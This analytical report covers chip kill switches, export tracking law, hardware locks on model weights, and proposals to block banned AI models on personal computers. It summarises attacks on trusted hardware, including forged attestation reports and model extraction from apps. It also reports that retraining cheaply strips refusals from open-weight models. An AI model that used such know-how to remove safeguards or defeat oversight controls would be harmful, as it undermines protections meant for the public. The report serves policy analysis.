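In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., Nvidia rejected proposals for chips that someone other than the owner could disable remotely (covered in GamingOnLinux, *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*, August 2025). Reber calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and notes that Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic systems. He compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

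Companies have repeatedly lost control of their signing keys or signed code they should not have. Nvidia, for example, signed the driver that lifted its first limit on cryptocurrency mining. If a licensing authority's key leaks, people who should not have licences can make their own, and if its servers fail for long enough, a hospital could lose the use of its equipment.

The objection is much weaker against location checks and signed reports, which do not disable anything. It doesn't apply to flexHEG's tamper response, which nobody can trigger remotely, but it does apply to the rule that blocks any chip that lacks a recent update.

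Nvidia's post contrasted kill switches with optional software that customers control. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the US to use its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify the location and identity of their chips. It has not given a start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. How well it would work against smugglers is unclear, because monitoring the chips of willing customers is much easier than monitoring those of someone trying to deceive the software.

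### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, a US congressman who used to design chips, told Reuters that he wanted a law to require tracking of exported AI chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, keeps only the tracking requirement.

In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding the Act to the annual defence bill. This version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism could be an on-site audit, a statement by a trusted company that it can account for all the chips, or a location check of the kind described above. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (a limit on where a chip will work), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It also does not cover chips inside the US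 or products not designed or marketed for AI data centres.

This makes the Act mostly a reporting law, and some of the reporting may be weak. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits only have to be "periodic". A data centre that knows when the auditors are coming could move chips in advance. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the work under an earlier version would require about ten more government employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031.

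The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) takes his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

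In early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that the last senator whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the final defence bill, and that the Act had changed very little. Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate.

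### Why the proposals leave out home computers

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the draft Act it examined explicitly excluded consumer hardware and edge devices, such as phones. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, FlexHEG designers Aarne and Petrie (2025) similarly think that consumer GPUs could probably be exempt. They want to govern the most powerful models, which they consider the most significant risk to international security. They accept that people would still have small amounts of unregistered computing power, because this probably wouldn't prevent the system from governing those models.

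Large training runs are also easier to detect than people running models at home. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That averages 150 kilowatts, the same as 300 gaming PCs drawing 500 watts each. A home PC running a finished model needs no more electricity than one running a demanding game.

Even the proposed licences would restrict training more than home use. If RAND's 1 percent limit applied to the arithmetic of the RTX 4090 in the earlier example, with its 10-gigabyte model, processing a 2,000-token prompt would take about 6 seconds instead of 0.06. The answer would then appear at almost the normal speed, because the arithmetic for each token would rise from 0.03 to only 3 milliseconds, and the card already needs 10 milliseconds to read the model from memory. Training a model would take about a hundred times longer.

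Exempting small machines will be harder to justify if small models become more dangerous. Ansari cites a paper in which Puri argues that models far below the usual thresholds can already pose significant safety risks. Puri also warns that simply lowering the thresholds would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

### Encrypted weights that only approved hardware can open

FlexHEG could lock models as well as govern chips. A developer could require that weights leave a device only in encrypted form, which only particular other flexHEG devices can decrypt. Customers could then run a model privately on their own premises but could not copy it or remove its safeguards.

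Companies are trying something similar with the trusted execution environments in today's servers. In September 2026, the security company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers who let customers run their models on hardware the customers control. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes an exchange that works like this:

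1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions for decrypting them.
2. The customer's server starts a protected program, which asks a key server for a number that it will use only once.
3. The processor, and the graphics card if the developer requires it, produces an attestation report. The report ties together the number, a measurement of the program and a temporary encryption key that belongs to this one launch.
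4. The key server checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the report is fresh.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key so that only this launch of the program can open it. Otherwise, it sends nothing.

OPAQUE says the exchange has worked on real hardware, including Nvidia's H100 and servers with AMD or Intel processors. All 91 public tests pass, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics card. The public demonstration runs the key server and the customer's program as one ordinary program, with a placeholder instead of a real key. The tests therefore show that the standard's logic works as written, but not that any real machine can keep the weights secret.

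The key server also can't distinguish a genuine protected program's report from one that an attacker has signed with an extracted key. Researchers exploited the same weakness in CyberLink's server, using a key from Intel's SGX to obtain the keys for 4K films. A developer can later withdraw access, which stops the server from releasing more keys but doesn't delete a copy of the weights that someone has already extracted.

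### How well locks on models have held

Phone apps provide the largest body of evidence. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), by Zhichuang Sun and colleagues, examined 46,753 popular Android apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran AI models on the phone. Of these, 41 percent did not protect their models, so anyone could copy them from the app's files. The researchers extracted models from 66 percent of the protected apps that they tested. Their methods were fairly simple, mostly running the app and searching memory for the decrypted model. Early Blu-ray software players had the same weakness.

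These were mostly small models for tasks such as recognising faces or bank cards, and many developers had made little effort to hide them. The figures reflect how weak ordinary practice was and do not measure how well the best available protection works.

Later research doesn't settle that question. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. About half the defence papers and a quarter of the attack papers dealt with model theft. Roughly a third of the attack papers, but none of the defence papers, dealt with inputs designed to fool a model. These counts reflect what researchers study rather than how often attacks succeed. However, Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that numerous studies have found ways around both software isolation and trusted execution environments.

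In autumn 2025, researchers announced three physical attacks on server hardware, which should offer better protection than a phone app. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, largely by the Georgia Tech and Purdue University team behind WireTap, extended the approach to the current type of memory and to newer protections from Intel and AMD. The team said its equipment cost less than $1,000.

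TEE.fail succeeded because the processors it attacked trade some security for speed. They encrypt everything they send to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone who can watch the connection to memory can recognise repeated values and eventually work out secrets, including the keys that sign attestation reports. More than twenty years earlier, Huang had read the Xbox's key from an unencrypted connection.

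The attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's data-centre chips, although the team did not break the chips themselves. Nvidia's protected mode depends on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, which runs the software that uses the graphics card. The researchers could forge the processor's report to make an AI program appear fully protected while it ran without that protection. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed their products to resist physical attacks of this kind.

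That limit is reasonable for a cloud company whose customers never enter the building, but it is a serious gap when the customer owns the server. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the new standard "protects the model from the customer", but that customer can open the machine. A developer can still reduce the risk by choosing customers carefully, inspecting their premises and suing those who break the contract. These measures make more sense with a few hundred companies than with millions of households.

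All these locks protect models whose weights the developer has kept secret. They do not restrict open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. The developer has no key left to withhold, and people can run their copies on hardware that has never sent an attestation report. The published version keeps working even if the developer encrypts the next one.

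## What blocking AI models on personal devices would require and cost

Preventing a home PC from running an open-weight model would require a control on the PC itself, and a few people have begun to call for one.

### Why open-weight models worry people

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the group's October 2025 estimate as about three months, so open models have stayed close without catching up.

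The most capable open models are usually too big for a home PC, but smaller models soon match them. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to score well on particular tests.

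Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as for help with malware, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to comply. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of AI on home computers, cites researchers who spent less than $200 to remove almost all the refusals from models with up to 70 billion parameters, while preserving most of the models' abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that such retraining can take only a few dozen examples and a few minutes, according to Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

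A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, fix weaknesses and close accounts, but it can do none of this when the model runs on someone else's PC.

### A safety certificate for every model

The 2026 forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes that graphics cards refuse to load any model without a safety certificate. It compares these certificates to the ones websites use for encrypted connections. The post presents the idea as one more precaution, not a complete solution.

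The comparison with websites is weak. A website's certificate confirms who controls the address, not that the site is trustworthy, and the browser checks it to protect the user. A model's certificate would have to cover safety, and the card would enforce it against the card's owner.

The post acknowledges that nobody knows how to prove a model safe. It suggests instead approving the version the developer published and refusing altered ones. This would block copies with their safeguards removed, but also the harmless versions that researchers and hobbyists make. The post therefore proposes applying the rule only to very powerful models. A card cannot determine how powerful a model is from its weights, so someone would have to identify the covered models for it.

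The check would be in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its cards. New cards generally need recent versions of CUDA, so their owners could not avoid the check by keeping an old version. Owners of older cards could, but according to the post, running the largest models on them would be slow and expensive. That argument is reasonable for models that need many cards, but not for those that fit on one. On GeForce cards, hobbyists have already removed limits that depended on Nvidia's signed code.

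One reader suggested building the check into the chip, as Apple does on the iPhone, but added that Nvidia's attestation technology has had much less testing than Apple's. According to the post, Nvidia's motives are a bigger obstacle than the engineering, because the company would be limiting what its customers can do with its products.

### The case against restricting open weights

In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24 with 25 signatories, Nvidia has since urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models. The signatories argue that these models let organisations use AI without paying the highest prices, depending on one supplier or sending their data elsewhere. They also argue that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can examine. They concede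 that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace.

Both sides have strong commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while companies with closed models compete against open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, believes closer scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. OpenAI later signed Nvidia's letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

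Gomes argues instead that restrictions push people towards places where nobody can supervise them. He cites a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees used forbidden AI tools. This shows that employees break bans, but not that bans increase dangerous use. His argument about fairness is stronger. Many poorer countries have no large AI data centres, so a small open model on an ordinary server may be the only AI they can run and adapt themselves. Gomes accepts some controls, and would add attestation to the hardware so that weights could circulate more safely.

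Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out an intermediate position on the Anthropic website. He opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo compulsory safety tests before release, and accepts that this requirement would need to be global to be effective.

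### Whom governments would bind

Most government measures bind developers. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It could do this because it controlled access to the models, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded.

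A US bill has the same limitation. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. A developer could slow or shut down only the copies it controls. In the EU, the strictest duties fall on developers whose models took more than 10^25 calculations to train. Gomes points out that removing a model's safeguards takes far too little computation to give the person who does it a developer's duties.

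China may do more than any Western government to limit the supply of new open models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft rules that would control exports of some advanced models. The thresholds include 10^26 training calculations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten. The rules would not restrict online access to Chinese AI services. The public consultation ran until November 15, 2026.

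Other US measures would restrict companies that use models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on a trade blacklist, which would have required US companies to get a licence to use their models. In July 2026, the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Amodei objects that such measures would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

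A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 binds data centres and their suppliers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that US chips need a licence if they are going to a data centre that will sell a large amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to an estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

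None of these measures requires a PC maker to block a model or makes it illegal for someone at home to run one.

### Stopping model X with a file hash

Suppose a law bans running a certain model, X, on PCs. The simplest blocker stores the hash of X's file and compares it with the hash of each large file that a program opens.

This method almost never mistakes another file for X, but it misses any copy that differs by even one byte. People alter models for ordinary reasons, such as shrinking them to fit on a graphics card with less memory or converting them for another program. Gomes notes that by 2025 the sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million models, and that users were increasingly adding altered versions of existing ones. The list would need a separate entry for every altered copy of X, and it would never include copies that people made at home.

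The blocker would have to run in the kernel, for the same reason anti-cheat software does. A blocker in the graphics driver would miss any model that ran on the PC's main processor. PCs too old to receive the blocker would still run X.

### Recognising the weights

A better blocker would compare the weights themselves and tolerate small differences. One common measure treats two lists of numbers, w and v, as directions and calculates how closely they align:

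similarity = (w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ...) / (length of w × length of v)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a result near 0 means they are unrelated. The table uses invented models with only four weights each.

| Model | Weights | Similarity to X |
|---|---|---|
| X as published | 8, −5, 3, 1 | 1.00 |
| X, shrunk to fit a smaller card | 8, −4, 4, 0 | 0.98 |
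| X, retrained to remove its safeguards | 8, −5, 2, 2 | 0.99 |
| X, retrained to translate medical notes | 7, −5, 3, 2 | 0.99 |
| New model trained on X's answers | 1, 6, 5, −2 | −0.11 |

The blocker now catches the altered copies, but it can't distinguish the dangerous one from the medical translator. It also misses the last model, which may have learned much of what X can do without copying any of its weights. Developers often train small models this way, using the answers of large ones, which is called distillation. The same model can also be stored as many different sets of numbers, so even a full copy of X may not resemble the original.

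To compare weights, the blocker needs them in readable form, which may exist only in memory. It would have to check the PC's ordinary memory as well as the graphics card's, because a model can run without a graphics card. If ordinary memory delivers 80 gigabytes a second, reading the 10-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take 125 milliseconds per token. The PC would then produce eight tokens, or about six words, a second, which is faster than most people read. Processing a 2,000-token prompt would take about 20 seconds on a processor that does a trillion calculations a second, but many users would accept the wait. An old PC with enough memory could also run the model, but more slowly.

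The blocker would therefore have to inspect ordinary memory, which also holds the owner's open documents, messages and passwords. It would also have to either inspect trusted execution environments, which are designed to prevent inspection, or stop unapproved programs from using them.

### Watching how the machine behaves

Nvidia's mining limiter detected cryptocurrency mining by its pattern of work rather than by looking for a file. Running a language model also produces a recognisable pattern, because the hardware reads the same gigabytes of weights for every token. Retraining does not change this pattern, so a blocker that detected it would also catch altered copies of a model.

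A detector that looks for the pattern of calculations in an AI model would also catch permitted models. Two models of the same design do the same calculations on different numbers, so the pattern shows that a model is running but not which one. Speech recognition, photo editing and the AI features in games involve similar calculations. The pattern is harder to pick out on the main processor, which runs every other program too. Older graphics cards have no such detector, and their owners can keep using drivers that lack one.

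To distinguish a banned model from a permitted one, the blocker would have to examine the model's weights or read the user's questions and the model's answers. Reading the answers might reveal dangerous use even of an unknown model, but it would mean monitoring people's private conversations.

### Allowing only approved models

With an allowlist, the PC runs only models that some authority has approved and signed, so it rejects altered copies of X without having to recognise them.

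If the authority spent one hour reviewing each of the two million models on Hugging Face, it would need 1,000 people for a year. People would also keep making new versions, and each would need its own approval.

The larger difficulty is that a computer has no clear way to tell a model from other data. A model is a set of numbers, and any program that can multiply and add can run it. The developer Ishan Anand built GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in a spreadsheet. To block all unapproved models, a PC would have to block nearly every unapproved program, because nearly any program could run one.

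The restrictions would have to cover programming languages, because an owner can use them to write a new program. They would also have to cover web browsers, which run programs from any website, and virtual machines, which can run another operating system. They would have to stop the owner from turning off Secure Boot, installing an unapproved operating system or changing the kernel. The PC would become something like a games console, and owners have used flaws in signed code to run unapproved programs on consoles too.

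Old PCs without the blocker could still run the models. A game publisher can turn away a PC that fails attestation because the player needs its server, but a downloaded model runs without one. A government could instead require banks, games and other online services to reject PCs without the blocker, perhaps through a ready-made test like Microsoft's baseline protection. Many PCs would not be ready, since only about 35 percent of Riot's players met the conditions for its on-demand mode in mid-2026. Owners could also keep an old PC for the model and use a newer one for everything else.

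### A thousand false alarms a day

Every method that tolerates altered copies will sometimes block the wrong thing. Assume that one billion PCs run the blocker and that it makes one mistake per million days of use on each PC:

1,000,000,000 PCs × 1 error / 1,000,000 PC-days = 1,000 false alarms a day

This detector would be exceptionally accurate, with an average PC going about 2,700 years between mistakes. The chance that an alarm is correct still depends on how many people run X. The table assumes the blocker catches 90 percent of them.

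| PCs running X each day | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |

The rarer the forbidden model, the more likely an alarm is to concern an innocent person. If each false alarm took an hour to investigate, the investigations alone would occupy 125 people working eight hours every day. A blocker that only closed the program would do less harm than one that reported the owner to the police, but it could still interrupt a hospital's software.

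Mistakes would also come in clusters. If a new entry on the list matched part of a popular photo editor, all the editor's users could get a false alarm on the same day. CrowdStrike's faulty file similarly caused failures all at once.

### Apple's plan to scan phones

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Checking files on the user's own device is called client-side scanning. Apple's design used NeuralHash, a fingerprint that tolerates small changes to a picture. Apple planned to review an account only after about 30 matches, and estimated that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year.

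Within two weeks, researchers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced two different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final and that a second check on its servers would catch such cases. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

Apple planned to reduce errors by acting only after multiple matches. A model blocker would have to act on a single match, because someone who runs a forbidden model may have only one such file.

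In October 2021, fourteen security researchers, including Ross Anderson, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, the best-known criticism of client-side scanning. They argued that a scanner built to find one kind of file can find any other kind if someone changes its list of targets, so governments would press for more entries. Users could not see what was on the list, and attackers could study the scanner on their own devices to learn how to avoid it or trigger false matches. Apple had promised to refuse such government demands and to use only images that child-protection organisations in at least two countries had listed.

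Some of these objections are weaker for AI models. An authority could publish the names and fingerprints of banned models, which nobody can do for abuse images. Outsiders could then check the fingerprints against the published weights, which would make it easier to notice an attempt to add political documents. There would still be pressure to widen the list. Film studios have spent decades trying to control copying, and they would have an obvious interest in a scanner on every PC.

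The EU has had a similar dispute since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law that could have forced messaging services to scan for child abuse material. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. In November 2025, EU governments agreed on a version that made scanning voluntary instead of compulsory. The governments and the Parliament then had to negotiate a final text.

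### What every owner would have to accept

A blocker would burden all owners, including the great majority who never wanted to run a blocked model. Each PC would need another component with kernel privileges or higher. Criminals have used signed anti-cheat drivers to disable antivirus software on computers where the game was never installed, and a flawed model blocker would give them a driver that every PC already trusted.

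Somebody would have to hold the key that signs updates to the list of blocked models, and anyone who stole it could block important programs on a billion PCs. The updates would have to be frequent because new models appear every week. The designers would also have to decide what a PC does when it cannot get updates. If it keeps using the old list, its owner can go offline and run any newer model. If it stops running models altogether, people with poor connections lose software they rely on.

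*Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), an NCC Group study for Google, warns that when many devices depend on one company's AI system, that system becomes a single point of failure and a large target. It gives the example of XZ Utils, a compression tool in which someone planted a backdoor. The damage was limited in 2024 partly because different versions of Linux used different versions of the tool. A compulsory blocker would remove that kind of variety.

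Privacy is one of the main reasons people run AI at home. *AI Goes Off the Grid* mentions researchers who used local models to remove patients' names from radiology reports, and lawyers who worry about sending confidential papers to a cloud service. A blocker that inspected memory could read those papers. It would not have to send them anywhere, but owners would have to trust the company that controlled it not to do so.

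Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, describe this dependence in AI assistants that are part of the operating system. They note that a malicious operating-system maker could read files, observe memory and send out a hostile update. More ordinary failures are also possible, such as a feature gaining access to more data after its original review. A model blocker would carry the same risks, and the owner could not turn the blocker off.

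Safety researchers would need exemptions because they remove models' safeguards to learn what an attacker could do, and the authority would have to decide who qualified. People who build their own Linux kernels would have to choose between doing that and running AI on their PCs. Small developers would have to wait for approval before their customers could run a new model.

### Banknotes and printed guns

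Some machines have blocked particular jobs for decades with little controversy. Many colour copiers won't copy banknotes because they detect a pattern of small circles, which the computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified in 2002. Some image editors, including Photoshop since 2003, have a separate detector that a group of central banks supplies without explaining how it works.

Banknote copying is unusually easy to block. Central banks design the notes, so they can put a mark on every genuine one, and forgers want to reproduce that mark so their copies look the same. There are few designs to recognise, and they change slowly. A false alarm usually just stops someone from making a photocopy. Skilled forgers use other equipment, but the detector only has to deter people who might try to forge notes on an office copier.

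Bills that appeared in California, New York and Washington State in early 2026 would similarly require 3D printers to detect and block designs for gun parts. California's would also create a list of approved printers and make it a crime to disable the blocking.

Detecting gun parts on a 3D printer is much harder than detecting banknotes, because gun parts carry no mark. A tube or a spring housing may have many harmless uses, and a designer can change a part's shape without changing what it does. The printer receives only instructions for moving its nozzle, often from open-source software that the owner can replace. AI models are more like gun parts than banknotes, because people who alter a model have no reason to preserve anything that identifies it.

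### Would some friction be enough?

Supporters can reply that a blocker doesn't have to stop everyone. Most people use the settings their computer came with, and many would give up if a model failed to start. Suppose 10,000 people would use a model to harm others and the blocker stopped 95 percent of them. The remaining 500 could still do damage, but the reduction in crimes such as fraud or harassment would be large.

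This is the best argument for a blocker, and the record of copy protection and anti-cheat software gives it some support, since both have delayed people or made them pay more. The argument is weaker for the most serious danger. If X could help one person start a pandemic, 500 users would be far too many, and they would probably include the most determined people. The friction might not last either, because one skilled person could share a version of X that got past the blocker.

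Websites that distribute models can create some of the same friction without inspecting anyone's PC. Hugging Face quickly removed a model trained on hateful posts from the forum 4chan, according to *AI Goes Off the Grid*. Copies remained available elsewhere, but people had to look for them. A rule for such sites applies to a few companies that already know what they host, and a mistaken removal affects one public file that outsiders can examine.

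Data-centre controls can reach the models that matter most at first. The most capable open-weight models need many expensive chips to run well, and the companies that rent out those chips hold their customers' contracts and payment records. The November rule already calls for exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' identities. It covers only customers from certain countries, but governments could apply similar checks to anyone who rents enough computing power to run a dangerous model for thousands of users.

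Such controls would not cover someone with a single gaming graphics card. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, that person will be able to run a model as good as today's best within 6 to 12 months, or somewhat later in practice. That delay helps against cyberattacks, because software companies can repair many flaws in weeks. It helps much less against an engineered virus, because Amodei expects even a fast defence to take several years.
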